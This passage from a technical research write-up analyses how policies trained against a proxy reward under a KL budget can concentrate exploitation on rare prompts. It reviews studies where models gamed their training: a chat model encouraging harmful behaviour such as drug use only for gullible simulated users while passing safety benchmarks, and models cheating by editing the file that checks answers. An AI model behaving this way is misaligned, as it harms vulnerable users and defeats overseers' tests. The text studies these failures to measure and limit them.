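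These ratios also hold approximately for other light-tailed errors when the budget is small, since the split then roughly follows error variance. The first correction to this rule comes from the skewness $\gamma_x$, which is positive when large overratings are more common than equally large underratings:

$$K(x)\approx\frac{\lambda^2\sigma_x^2}{2}\Big(1+\tfrac{2}{3}\,\lambda\,\sigma_x\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

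Variance alone predicts how KL is split between prompts only while the tilt is weak. If two prompts both have error standard deviation 1, but one error is Gaussian (skewness 0) and the other is exponential (skewness 2), they receive nearly the same KL at $\lambda=0.1$, 0.0050 and 0.0058 nats respectively. At $\lambda=0.5$ they receive 0.13 and 0.31 nats, and at $\lambda=0.9$ they receive 0.41 and 6.7 nats.

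### Exponential tails

Suppose that the error on prompt $x$, before centring, exceeds $t$ with probability $\exp(-t/b_x)$. The scale $b_x$ is both its mean and its standard deviation. After centring,

$$\psi_x(\lambda)=-\log(1-b_x\lambda)-b_x\lambda,$$

which is finite only for $\lambda<1/b_x$. The tilt of an exponential distribution is another exponential with a longer scale, just as the tilt of a Gaussian is another Gaussian, as Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, observe. If $u=1/(1-b_x\lambda)$ is the factor by which the scale grows, then

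$$K(x)=u-1-\log u,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{q_\lambda}[e(x,y)]=b_x(u-1).$$

Expected error is therefore $b_x(K(x)+\log u)$, which is at least $b_xK(x)$. Every nat adds at least $b_x$ points, however many nats the policy has already used. With Gaussian error, the gain from another nat falls towards zero. Mroueh proves an upper bound for sub-gamma tails, a wider class between the Gaussian and the exponential. The bound has a square-root term and a linear term, and for the exponential error here it equals $b_x\sqrt{2K(x)}+b_xK(x)$.

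The constant return strongly affects how the KL budget is split across prompts. The most exploitative policy uses one $\lambda$ for all prompts, and this $\lambda$ must stay below the reciprocal of the largest scale. Once $\lambda$ is close to that limit, almost all of any further budget goes to the prompts with the largest scale.

In one example, $b_x=1$ on 99% of prompts, $b_x=5$ on the remaining 1%, and the budget is 1 nat. Since $\lambda<0.2$, each prompt with $b_x=1$ receives at most $0.2/0.8+\log 0.8\approx 0.027$ nats. The table compares this example with Gaussian errors that have the same standard deviations.

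| Error distribution | $K(x)$, ordinary prompts | $K(x)$, rare prompts | Average error, best split | Average error, equal split | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.81 | 20 | 1.57 | 1.47 | 1.07 |
| Exponential | 0.026 | 97 | 5.35 | 2.23 | 2.40 |

In the exponential case, the rare prompts receive 97% of the budget, and their expected error is about 510 points, compared with 11 under an equal split. An ordinary prompt has an expected error of 0.25 points, compared with 2.1 under the equal split.

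With exponential errors, the result depends little on how rare the exploitable prompts are. If one prompt in 10,000 has the larger scale instead of one in 100, the best average error falls only from 5.35 to 5.12 points, because each such prompt receives a hundred times as much KL and produces about a hundred times as much error. With Gaussian errors, prompts that rare would leave the ratio at almost exactly 1. As the budget grows, the ratio for exponential errors approaches the largest scale divided by the mean scale, which is 4.8 in the example.

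These results require the error distribution to stay exponential far into the tail. With one exploitable prompt in 10,000, the policy would use about 9,700 nats on each such prompt and reach an error near 49,000 points. A real proxy's largest errors would be far smaller. The 97 nats in the table are more plausible, but they still require errors of about 500 points, which may not exist.

For some errors, the log-moment function and its slope are still finite at the largest possible $\lambda$, so the tilt reaches that $\lambda$ at a finite KL. Breuer and Csiszár (2013) treat this case in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, which studies the same kind of worst case as Hu and Hong, with the loss on a financial portfolio as the cost. For example, if the error has density proportional to $e^{-t}t^{-4}$ for $t\ge 1$, the largest $\lambda$ is 1. The tilt reaches it at a KL of 0.15 nats, where it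 has cancelled the exponential factor and left a power law. Breuer and Csiszár prove that beyond this KL the ceiling rises linearly, here by one point per nat. No distribution attains the ceiling there, but policies can come arbitrarily close by moving a little probability very far into the power-law tail.

### Heavy tails within a prompt

When the error on a prompt has a heavy tail from the start, a policy can exploit that error with almost no KL divergence. By Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues, for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon>0$, there is another distribution with a mean above $M$ and a KL divergence from the original below $\varepsilon$.

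The proof constructs such a distribution from a threshold $t$ and a constant $c$. Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability that the error exceeds $t$ under the reference policy. The new policy multiplies the probability of every response above the threshold by the same factor, which raises their total probability from $\bar F(t)$ to $c/t$. It scales down the probabilities of all other responses by a second common factor. Responses above the threshold have errors greater than $t$, so they contribute at least $(c/t)\times t=c$ points to the expected error. The other responses keep nearly all of their probability, so they contribute almost as much as before.

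Since there are only two factors, the KL divergence has only two terms:

$$\Big(1-\frac{c}{t}\Big)\log\frac{1-c/t}{1-\bar F(t)}+\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}.$$

As $t$ grows, the term for the scaled-down responses goes to zero. The other term is at most $(c/t)\log(1/\bar F(t))$. For an exponential tail with scale $b$, the logarithm is $t/b$, so this bound stays at $c/b$ nats for every threshold $t$. For a heavy tail, $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the total KL divergence goes to zero while the gain remains at least $c$. Since $c$ can be arbitrarily large, the expected error is unbounded.

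The table applies this with $c=10$ to the power law used earlier, in which the error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. The gain is 15 points instead of 10 because errors above $t$ average $1.5t$.

| Threshold $t$ | Reference probability of exceeding it | Policy's probability of exceeding it | KL (nats) | Rise in expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in $10^6$ | 10% | 1.06 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 1 in $10^9$ | 1% | 0.15 | 15 |
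| 10,000 | 1 in $10^{12}$ | 0.1% | 0.020 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in $10^{18}$ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 15 |

Tails much thinner than a power law have the same property. If the error exceeds $t$ with probability $\exp(-\sqrt t)$, a threshold of 10,000 gives a gain of about 10 points for 0.09 nats. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a related example for tails of the form $\exp(-t^\theta)$ with $\theta$ below 1. Given $n$ independent values, a selector picks the largest with probability proportional to $1/\log n$ and otherwise picks one at random. As $n$ grows, the KL-based measure of how much the choice depends on the values stays bounded, but the expected value of the selector's pick goes to infinity.

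The result predates its use for language models. Breuer and Csiszár proved in 2013 that the worst expected loss is infinite at every KL radius whenever the log-moment function has no finite value in the relevant direction. Kruse and colleagues point out that for some models, including lognormal and power-law ones, every KL ball, however small, contains distributions with no finite mean.

Theorem 3 of Kwa and colleagues extends the construction to a language model. The policy reweights complete responses by a factor that depends only on their score, so the relative probabilities of responses with the same score don't change. By the chain rule, the KL between the response distributions then equals the KL between the score distributions. Next-token probabilities can represent any distribution over responses, so some policy implements the construction. Kwa and colleagues state the theorem for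 the proxy reward, but it also holds for the error.

Their proof covers a single prompt but extends to many. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed on a share $p > 0$ of prompts, which may be tiny. A policy can copy the reference on all other prompts and, on each heavy-tailed one, reach an expected error above $M/p$ with a KL below $\varepsilon$ nats. The average error is then above $M$, and the average KL is below $p\varepsilon$. So no average KL budget, however small, limits the average error. The policy does not need a large KL on any prompt, since $K(x)$ is below $\varepsilon$ on all of them, so capping each prompt's KL would not help either.

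The effect on true reward depends on that reward's own tail. If it is light-tailed, Theorem 2 of Kwa and colleagues implies that true reward returns to the reference level as the KL goes to zero. The proxy reward is then enormously higher, but the policy is no better than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. The policy in the last row of the table behaves almost exactly like the reference in 99,999 responses out of 100,000.

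### Whether training would find the heavy tail

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. With a heavy-tailed proxy reward, the usual objective of expected reward minus $\beta$ times KL has no maximum for any $\beta$, so the result depends on the path that training takes. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL both grow without limit than that KL shrinks to zero. Reinforcement learning also learns only from responses that the policy produces, and the reference produces the responses in the table's third row once in a trillion attempts. Training could reach them only in stages, through less extreme responses that resemble them.

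Best-of-$n$ sampling cannot reproduce the construction either, because it raises a response's probability by at most a factor of $n$, whereas the policy in the third row raises the probability of some responses by a factor of a billion. Zhang and colleagues prove that for tails of the form $\exp(-t^\theta)$, the gain from best-of-$n$ grows no faster than $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. The gain grows faster with heavier tails but stays finite for every $n$.

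That difference suggests replacing KL with a divergence that is more sensitive to large probability ratios. Zhang and colleagues use the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$, which raises the ratio to a power, averages the result, and then takes a logarithm. In the third row of the table, the KL is 0.02 nats, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 13.8. They prove that limiting this divergence puts a finite ceiling on the gain when the error has tails of the form $\exp(-t^\theta)$, and that the ceiling grows as the limit to the power $1/\theta$.

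Light tails alone do not guarantee a good outcome. Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues assumes that true reward and error are light-tailed and independent, and that true reward has no upper limit. Under these assumptions, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without bound as $\beta$ falls to zero. Independence is essential to the argument because it lets the tilt $\exp(\lambda\hat r)$ factor into separate tilts of the true reward and the error. Tilting the error then uses up KL without lowering the true reward.

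Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds in practice, and they show that a slight dependence is enough to lose the guarantee. In their counterexample, the true reward is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 on responses whose true reward is within one standard deviation of the mean, and is zero on all others. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, yet almost all responses that score above a very high threshold have middling true reward and large errors.

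### Heavy tails only across prompts

Under an average budget, the exploitable error can be unlimited even if the error is Gaussian on every prompt. An infinite $\mathbb{E}_x[\sigma_x^2]$ is enough, and this happens when a few prompts have extremely large error scales.

The formula $\sqrt{2K\,\mathbb{E}_x[\sigma_x^2]}$ suggests that the average error is unbounded when $\mathbb{E}_x[\sigma_x^2]$ is infinite, but its derivation assumed a finite mean. A truncation argument avoids this assumption. The policy copies the reference on every prompt with $\sigma_x$ above some limit $s$. Let $V_s$ be the mean of $\sigma_x^2$ over all prompts, counting the excluded ones as zero. Since $V_s$ is finite, the policy can use $K(x)=K\sigma_x^2/V_s$ on the remaining prompts. This averages to $K$ over all prompts and gives an average error of $\sqrt{2KV_s}$. As $s$ increases, $V_s$ grows without limit, and so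 does the error.

Suppose $\sigma_x$ exceeds $s$ with probability $s^{-1.5}$ for $s\ge1$. Its mean is 3, so splitting a 2-nat budget equally across prompts gives an average error of 6 points. For the truncated policy, $V_s=3(\sqrt s-1)$.

| Largest error scale exploited | Share of prompts above it | Average error | Largest $K(x)$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 10.4 | 741 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 34.5 | 673,000 |
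| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 109 | 667 million |

The last column shows that the policy needs an enormous KL on a very small number of prompts, which is why a per-prompt cap restores a finite ceiling in this case. When the heavy tails were within a prompt, the policy could reach any error with a fraction of a nat on each prompt. It is unclear how much of the gain's divergence a language model could achieve, because 741 nats is conceivable for a long response but 673,000 nats is not.

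Exponential tails within prompts make the condition much easier to meet. If the scales $b_x$ have no upper limit across prompts, the gain is unlimited, no matter how quickly large scales become rare. For any $B$, the policy can put its whole budget on prompts with $b_x>B$. If these prompts make up a share $p$ of the total, each receives $K/p$ nats. Every nat adds more than $B$ points to a prompt's error, so together they add more than $p\times B\times K/p=BK$ points to the average error. Since $B$ can be arbitrarily large, so can the average error. Under an equal split, the average error stays bounded if the mean scale is finite.

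A histogram of proxy errors pooled from many prompts cannot show whether the tails are heavy within each prompt or only the scale varies between prompts. Suppose again that the error is Gaussian on each prompt and $\log\sigma_x$ has a normal distribution with median scale 1 and $s=1$. The pooled error is heavy-tailed because some prompts have very large scales, and the bound computed from it is infinite at every budget. But $\mathbb{E}_x[\sigma_x^2]$ is 7.4, so at 2 nats no policy that faces a fixed prompt distribution can exceed an average error of 5.4 points. Measuring whether tails are heavy within prompts requires many responses to the same prompt.

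### Bounded error with a rare exploit

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward function prevents catastrophic Goodhart. A bound on the error rules out unlimited gains and forces the error to zero as the KL goes to zero. But training uses a KL budget well above zero, where a bounded error can still reach its maximum on some prompts.

Suppose that on some prompt the proxy overrates one response, or one group of responses, by $B$ points relative to all the others. Call it an exploit, and let $q$ be its reference probability. The least KL that raises its probability to $\alpha$ is

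$$\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{q}+(1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-q}.$$

When $q$ is much smaller than $\alpha$, raising the exploit's probability from $q$ to $\alpha$ takes roughly $\alpha\log(\alpha/q)$ nats of KL and increases the expected error by about $\alpha B$ points. Making the exploit certain takes $\log(1/q)$ nats and increases the expected error by almost $B$ points.

The error per nat is therefore about $B/\log(1/q)$. Rarity enters only through a logarithm, so it offers limited protection. A 10-point exploit with a reference probability of one in a million gives 0.72 points per nat, and making it a million times rarer only halves that. A 100-point exploit with a reference probability of $10^{-40}$ gives 1.09 points per nat.

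The most exploitative split applies the same tilt to every prompt, which multiplies the odds of each exploit by $e^{\lambda B}$. An exploit's probability therefore reaches one half when $1/\lambda$ is about $B/\log(1/q)$, its error per nat. For the one-in-a-million exploit, the probability goes from 10% to 90% as $\lambda$ rises from 1.16 to 1.60. So at any given budget, the policy nearly always uses exploits whose error per nat is well above $1/\lambda$ and almost never uses those well below it.

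Suppose 1% of prompts have the one-in-a-million exploit worth 10 points, and the proxy is exact on the rest. Making the exploit certain on every affected prompt takes 13.8 nats on each, or 0.138 nats averaged over all prompts. If the policy instead splits the same budget equally across all prompts, the exploit's probability rises to only 1.6%, and the expected error on the affected prompts is 0.16 points instead of 10. The best split therefore produces 63 times as much error as the equal one.

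With an error range of $M=10$ points, the ceiling for bounded errors, $M\sqrt{K/2}$, is 2.6 points, far above the true maximum average of 0.1. The ceiling doesn't show that on 1% of prompts the policy always gives the worst response that the proxy can be made to reward, and an average of 0.1 makes the policy look harmless. Whether a bound of $M$ on the error is reassuring depends on how harmful an error of that size is. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the proxy gives a dangerous answer the top score, an error of 1 is as bad as an error can be.

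Some exploits are too rare and too small to matter. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that score highly under Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The best sequence they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model Llama 2-chat. Producing it in 1% of responses would use 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the expected reward by less than 0.03 points.

Simple behaviours can require much less KL. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, trained a policy to play a teacher in a chat. The base model, Mixtral, wrote the student's lines, and the reward was a sentiment score between 0 and 1 for each student reply. The policy was designed to keep the KL of the whole 256-token episode within a budget of 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, it learned to leave its turns empty. The student's replies were then empty too, and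 the sentiment model gave each one a neutral 0.5, so many short empty turns added up to a good total reward.

Most of the KL came from the first few empty turns. After those, the base model gave a high probability to further empty replies, so continuing them added very little KL. In longer chats with the same total budget, empty replies were at least as frequent. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the base model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's in 88.7% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat policy's in 84.7%.

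Cohen and colleagues argue that the training data can't explain why silence required so little KL divergence. Ten nats correspond to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and they doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores the student in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations. The base model gives this behaviour a higher probability than the people who wrote its training data would, because it was not trained on enough data to rule the behaviour out.

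Their main theorem makes this precise for an idealized predictor that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis, with more weight on those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis about how a trusted person acts, there is another that predicts the same actions until some new kind of event occurs, and reward-seeking actions from then on. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two, so the alternative keeps some weight. If its program is 100 bits longer, its weight is at least $2^{-100}$ of the original's, and a policy can switch to it with a KL divergence of about 69 nats. This figure does not depend on how safely the person behaved, or on how long the reward-seeking lasts after the switch.

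Language models only approximate such a predictor, and the experiment did not test whether reward-maximizing behaviour is simple in general. But if the theorem roughly carries over to language models, exploits require the least KL on prompts unlike anything in the reference model's training data. With an average budget of 1 nat, a policy could make a 69-nat switch on one prompt in 69.

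## Do trained models concentrate their changes on exploitable prompts?

A trained model shares its parameters across prompts and learns from a limited number of sampled responses, so its split of the KL budget may be far from the most exploitative one. Testing this would require measuring both the divergence $K(x)$ and the proxy error that the policy gained, on the same prompts after training. As of December 2026, no published study of a language model appears to report both. Existing experiments measure behaviour on different kinds of prompt, divergence at different tokens, or reward-model error without training a policy.

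### Harmful replies to 2% of users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model, on ratings from simulated users. In one of their four settings, the model plays a therapist and users write about problems such as gambling, smoking or overspending. Another copy of Llama predicts how the user would rate the reply from 1 to 10, and this prediction is the proxy reward.

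The ratings are badly wrong only for some users. Williams and colleagues told the rating model that a *gameable* user wants the chatbot to approve of the harmful behaviour, and that any other user wants advice against it. Each prompt also includes notes on the user's character, which for gameable users suggest someone who is gullible or depends heavily on the chatbot. The prompts from gameable users are therefore the exploitable ones, and the policy can recognize them from the notes.

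Training consisted of repeated rounds of Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from single responses labelled good or bad. In each round, the model had one conversation with each user in a new set. The highest-rated 1/16 of conversations became good examples, and the lowest-rated 1/16 became bad ones.

Williams and colleagues found that when 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful behaviour while still giving appropriate advice to the vast majority of other users. They saw little sign that the effect would fade at smaller shares. They also tested a model trained with 10% gameable users on two versions of a profile of a restaurant owner three days into giving up methamphetamine. The versions differed only in the owner's character traits. The model told the owner with gameable traits to take a small dose to get through the week, but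 argued against it when he had the other traits.

In further runs, half of the users were gameable and the clue to a user's type varied.

| Clue to the user's type | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| A fairly clear hint in the user's message, without character notes | Harmful replies to gameable users, sooner than with the notes |
| A faint hint in the message | It struggled to tell users apart after one message, but not after two |
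| Favourite colour in the notes, red for gameable users and blue for others | Harmful replies to gameable users, sooner than with notes about gullibility |
| No clue until the conversation was under way | Harmful in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with others |

The colour result suggests that a policy can use any feature that predicts proxy error to target exploitable prompts, even one with no connection to the user's vulnerability. In the last row, the policy could not reliably tell the two groups apart, and some of the harm reached users whose ratings did not reward it.

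Standard benchmarks mostly did not detect the change. Williams and colleagues ran two benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one for toxic language. Training often left the scores unchanged even when every user was gameable, and with 2% gameable users the scores no longer differed from the original model's. Adding ordinary safety data to the training mix improved the models' benchmark scores but did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up three quarters of the mix.

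The experiment shows concentrated *behaviour*, which is weaker evidence for concentrated KL than it may seem. Williams and colleagues do not report KL by user group. They set KTO's coefficient $\beta$ to 0.1, but KTO's loss isn't expected reward minus $\beta$ times KL, so training imposed no average KL budget. Each round also compared conversations with different users, not several replies to the same user. The users were simulated, though Williams and colleagues argue that this matters less than it might because only a small minority of real users would need to give such feedback.

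Two hypothetical cases show what the KL figures might have been. Suppose training changed replies only for the gameable 2% of users, who now always get a kind of reply that the original model gave with probability $e^{-10}$. Then $K(x)$ is 10 nats for those users, and the average over all users is only 0.2 nats. Now suppose training also changed the tone of replies to the other 98%, making $K(x)$ 1 nat for each of them. The average becomes 1.18 nats, and gameable users account for 17% of it. The second case is at least plausible, because the rating model had instructions to mark down long or scripted-sounding replies to every user. A judge that checks only for harmful advice could not distinguish the two cases.

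### Other evidence that exploitation depends on the prompt

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning, using an oracle (a separate check of correctness) to identify outputs that earn proxy reward without deserving it. Such outputs were more common among samples whose proxy reward had risen than among all samples. This held for two reward designs at two model sizes, and the gap narrowed when the reward design improved. We would expect this pattern from concentrated exploitation, but the comparison uses only scores. Changing a few tokens can be enough to turn a low score into a high one, so a large gain in proxy reward need not mean a large $K(x)$.

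*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows that a learned exploit can depend sharply on the wording of a prompt. Its models solve arithmetic puzzles by writing code, and they can cheat by changing the file that checks the answer. In one experiment, every training prompt ended with an extra sentence saying that the test would pass if the model made no errors. Two Qwen models learned to cheat on nearly all of these prompts, but they almost stopped cheating when the researchers removed the sentence at test time.

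So one network can behave very differently on two nearly identical sets of prompts. But since every training prompt contained the sentence, the experiment doesn't show that training on a mixture would single out a few exploitable prompts, as training did in the therapy setting.

### A fixed KL budget within one conversation

Cohen and colleagues, whose teacher chatbot learned to leave its turns empty, enforced an explicit KL budget. They had first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty, the policy never started learning.

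They therefore built the limit into the network. At each token, an extra output sets the fraction of the remaining budget to use. The software mixes the network's proposed distribution with the reference distribution so that the KL at that token matches that amount if possible. It then subtracts the log-ratio of the sampled token from the budget. The policy can diverge anywhere in the conversation, as long as the total stays within 10 or 20 nats.

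The 20-nat policy used most of its KL to switch to empty replies. It also changed from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty turns into the 256 tokens and so earned more reward. Like the switch to empty replies, this change needed a burst of KL only once. The 10-nat policy had too little KL to change the spacing or make every reply empty, but it still used almost all of its budget moving in that direction.

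GPT-3.5-turbo chose the reference model's teaching over that of either policy, and chose the 10-nat policy's teaching over the 20-nat policy's in 82.3% of comparisons. When asked which teacher was more complex and unpredictable, it chose the reference model over the 20-nat policy 96% of the time and over the 10-nat policy 71% of the time. These results come from three 20-nat runs and three 10-nat runs. Cohen and colleagues discarded a fourth 10-nat run because it gained much less reward than the others.

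The behaviour may have appeared early partly because of the design. Before training, the network allots one sixteenth of the remaining budget to each token. If the proposed distribution diverged enough to use each allotment in full, the policy would use 96% of its budget in the teacher's first 50 tokens. Training could change the fraction, but the kind of behaviour the policy found is still better evidence than its timing.

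More importantly, every conversation began with the same short transcript, so the experiment had only one prompt. It shows concentration across tokens, but it cannot show how a policy would divide a KL budget between prompts.

*Sparse but Critical* finds that ordinary training also concentrates its changes on a minority of tokens. It compares next-token distributions before and after reinforcement learning on competition mathematics problems, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DAPO, an algorithm without a KL penalty, more than 83% of token positions had almost no divergence. With SimpleRL, a recipe that restricts updates more tightly, over 98% did. These percentages pool tokens from all the problems, so we can't tell from them whether the highly divergent tokens are spread across problems or mostly in a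 few.

### Samples of reward and the tails of error

How much a policy can gain from concentration depends on the tails of the error, which are hard to observe. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens that Llama 7B-chat generated.

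The small model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's on the text from Llama. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret because they skewed slightly to the right and included one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimator, which uses the largest values in a sample to estimate how slowly a power-law tail falls, stayed near 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated over the rest. Kwa and colleagues considered this consistent with a light tail. They also gave more weight to the text from Llama because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

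These samples provide little evidence about the tail on any one prompt, because each sequence from Llama began with five random tokens instead of a user's question, and the analysis pooled all 16,000. A pooled sample can look heavy-tailed when only the error scale varies between prompts, as the lognormal example in the previous section showed. It can also look light-tailed when a few prompts have heavy tails. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed on one prompt in 1,000, where it exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, and light-tailed on the rest. A sample of 16,000 responses to different prompts would contain about 16 from the heavy-tailed ones, and the chance that any of those 16 has an error above 10 is 1.6%. Yet a policy could make its average error on this distribution arbitrarily large with almost no KL.

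The number of responses per prompt is a separate limit. Even if all 16,000 responses answered the same prompt, they would rarely include one with a probability far below 1 in 16,000. Making a 1-in-16,000 response certain takes 9.7 nats, so the sample would give little direct information about what a policy could reach with 20 or 100 nats on that prompt.

Kwa and colleagues also measured proxy reward, not proxy error. They infer light-tailed error from light-tailed proxy reward, and note that the inference can fail when true reward and error are both heavy-tailed and cancel. They expect this to be unusual, but a case is easy to imagine. Suppose a few responses are disastrous, with true rewards of −100 or −1,000, and the reward model gives them all an average score. The proxy reward then has no tail, but the error on those responses is +100 or +1,000.

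Training would not favor such responses, because their scores are ordinary. Their error would matter if they came with something the proxy does reward. A heavy-tailed reward is harmless when the error is not heavy-tailed, which can happen when a reward model gives a few responses enormous scores because they really are that good.

### Reward-model error on different prompts

Developers usually grade a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it ranks two responses to a prompt in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* defines accuracy separately for each prompt but takes the mean over a set of prompts, which hides variation between them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives a reason to care which prompts are in the set. It tests how well accuracy predicts which reward model will train the best policy. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, correlated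 negatively with the policies' results and was a much worse predictor than accuracy on the training prompts.

Research on best-of-$n$ sampling has produced the most detailed data on where reward models fail. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 reward models on five tasks (mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming), with 32 responses to each prompt. The top-scoring eighth of responses had a lower share of correct answers than the full set in 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all on the programming test, MBPP+. With the reward model Starling-7B, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the rate of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points.

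Best-of-32 uses at most 2.5 nats on every prompt, so these differences come from the reward models and not from an uneven split of KL. Exploitability can therefore vary a great deal between types of prompt. But Gui and colleagues averaged over the prompts in each task and did not train any policies.

The study also tests whether scores alone could reveal the problem, by using different measures to predict which combinations would benefit from a smaller $n$. It rates each measure by its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The spread of the highest scores had an AUC of 0.355. The correctness of the highest-scoring responses had an AUC of 0.983, and ordinary ranking accuracy had 0.972, but both of these measures need correctness labels. These results support the distinction between the tail of reward and the tail of error, although only 9 of the 130 test cases benefited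 from a smaller $n$.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used far more responses per prompt. They scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model, with several leading open reward models. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. That combination is dangerous. Let $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ be the mean and standard deviation of scores for correct answers, and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ those for wrong ones. If both are Gaussian and $\sigma_w>\sigma_c$, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

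$$n^\star=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If the means are 3 points apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, this happens at about 90 samples, or 3.5 nats. If the means are only 2 points apart, it happens at about 7 samples, or 1.1 nats. Two prompts with similar average accuracy could therefore reach this turning point at quite different amounts of KL. Yano and colleagues summarize the means and variances by experimental setting, but their data could also be used to calculate the turning point for each problem.

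*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to measuring $e(x,y)$ itself. Its dataset has 800 prompts, with 12,600 responses to each from a small Pythia model. Every response has a proxy score and a "gold" score from another reward model, which is treated as the true reward. One could put the two scores on a common scale, subtract them, and estimate the error variance $\sigma_x^2$ and much of the log-moment function $\psi_x$ for every prompt. Reward hacking was more apparent when the proxy had less training data. The paper suggests a possible explanation, which is that the errors of such proxies vary more sharply from one input to another.

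Estimating a tail separately for each prompt is also feasible. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) applies a Hill estimator to each prompt's candidate responses to decide how cautiously to select among them. It fixes the number of top responses used in the estimate at about $\sqrt N$, or 5–10% of $N$, where $N$ is the number of candidates. Using more would include responses from the body of the distribution, and using fewer would make the estimate noisier. The method estimates the tail of the proxy reward, but with gold scores the same estimator could be applied to the proxy's error.

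### A measurement that would connect KL and error

All the parts of a direct test exist. It would need three steps:

1. Before training, draw a fixed set of prompts and sample many reference responses to each. Score them with the proxy and with a trusted measure, such as a gold reward model or a reliable checker, to estimate $\sigma_x$ and $\psi_x$.
2. Train with an ordinary penalty on average KL, then sample many responses from the new policy on the same prompts. Estimate $K(x)$ and the rise in expected error on each one.
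3. Train a second policy on the trusted measure instead of the proxy, to the same average KL.

The third step is necessary because a policy also uses more KL where true quality varies. If training exploits the proxy as the theory predicts, the first policy should diverge more than the second on prompts with a large $\sigma_x$, and its error should rise most on those prompts. Because all prompts share the same tilt strength, $K(x)$ should also be roughly proportional to the variance of the proxy reward under the reference policy when the budget is small. If $K(x)$ were nearly equal on all prompts, shared parameters or the training algorithm would be preventing the policy from concentrating its KL on exploitable prompts.

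Researchers can estimate $K(x)$ by averaging the log-ratios of sampled responses separately for each prompt instead of over the whole batch. Training programs that control KL from sampled responses already compute these log-ratios, as *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes.

An estimate of $K(x)$ from only a few responses can be noisy, though. Suppose that on some prompt the policy gives one particular response 10% of the time, where the reference gives it with probability $e^{-10}$, and otherwise behaves like the reference. $K(x)$ is then 0.67 nats, but an estimate from 16 responses has a standard error of 0.59. With 1,000 responses, the standard error falls to 0.07. Amini and colleagues found that the noise differs between prompts, and that one common correction made the estimate unstable on some of them. The most stable estimator in their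 comparison computes the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at every position, instead of using only the token that the policy sampled.

The therapy experiment would be a good place to start, because its code is public and its proxy error is easy to define. For a gameable user, the error is the rating under the gameable instructions minus the rating the same reply would receive under the ordinary ones. Measuring $K(x)$ for each group would show how much of the divergence goes to the gameable 2%. A run with no gameable users would show how much comes from changes that training makes for everyone, such as a change in tone.

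## What a KL limit on every prompt fixes and what it leaves open

In the running example, the most exploitative split puts 100 nats on each rare prompt. The obvious fix is a *per-prompt cap*, which requires $K(x) \le \kappa$ on every prompt. If $\kappa$ is no larger than the average budget $K$, the average budget no longer matters, and the most exploitative policy uses $\kappa$ nats wherever more KL still adds error. A developer might instead keep the average budget and add a cap above $K$, so that some prompts can exceed the average but none can reach 100 nats.

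### The split under both limits

With both limits, the most exploitative policy solves

$$\max_{K(x)\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[G_x(K(x))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_x[K(x)]\le K\ \text{ and }\ K(x)\le\kappa\ \text{ for every } x.$$

Let $K_x(\lambda)$ be the KL that a tilt of strength $\lambda$ uses on prompt $x$, counted as infinite if the error's tail is too fat for that tilt to exist. For $\kappa>K$, the solution is

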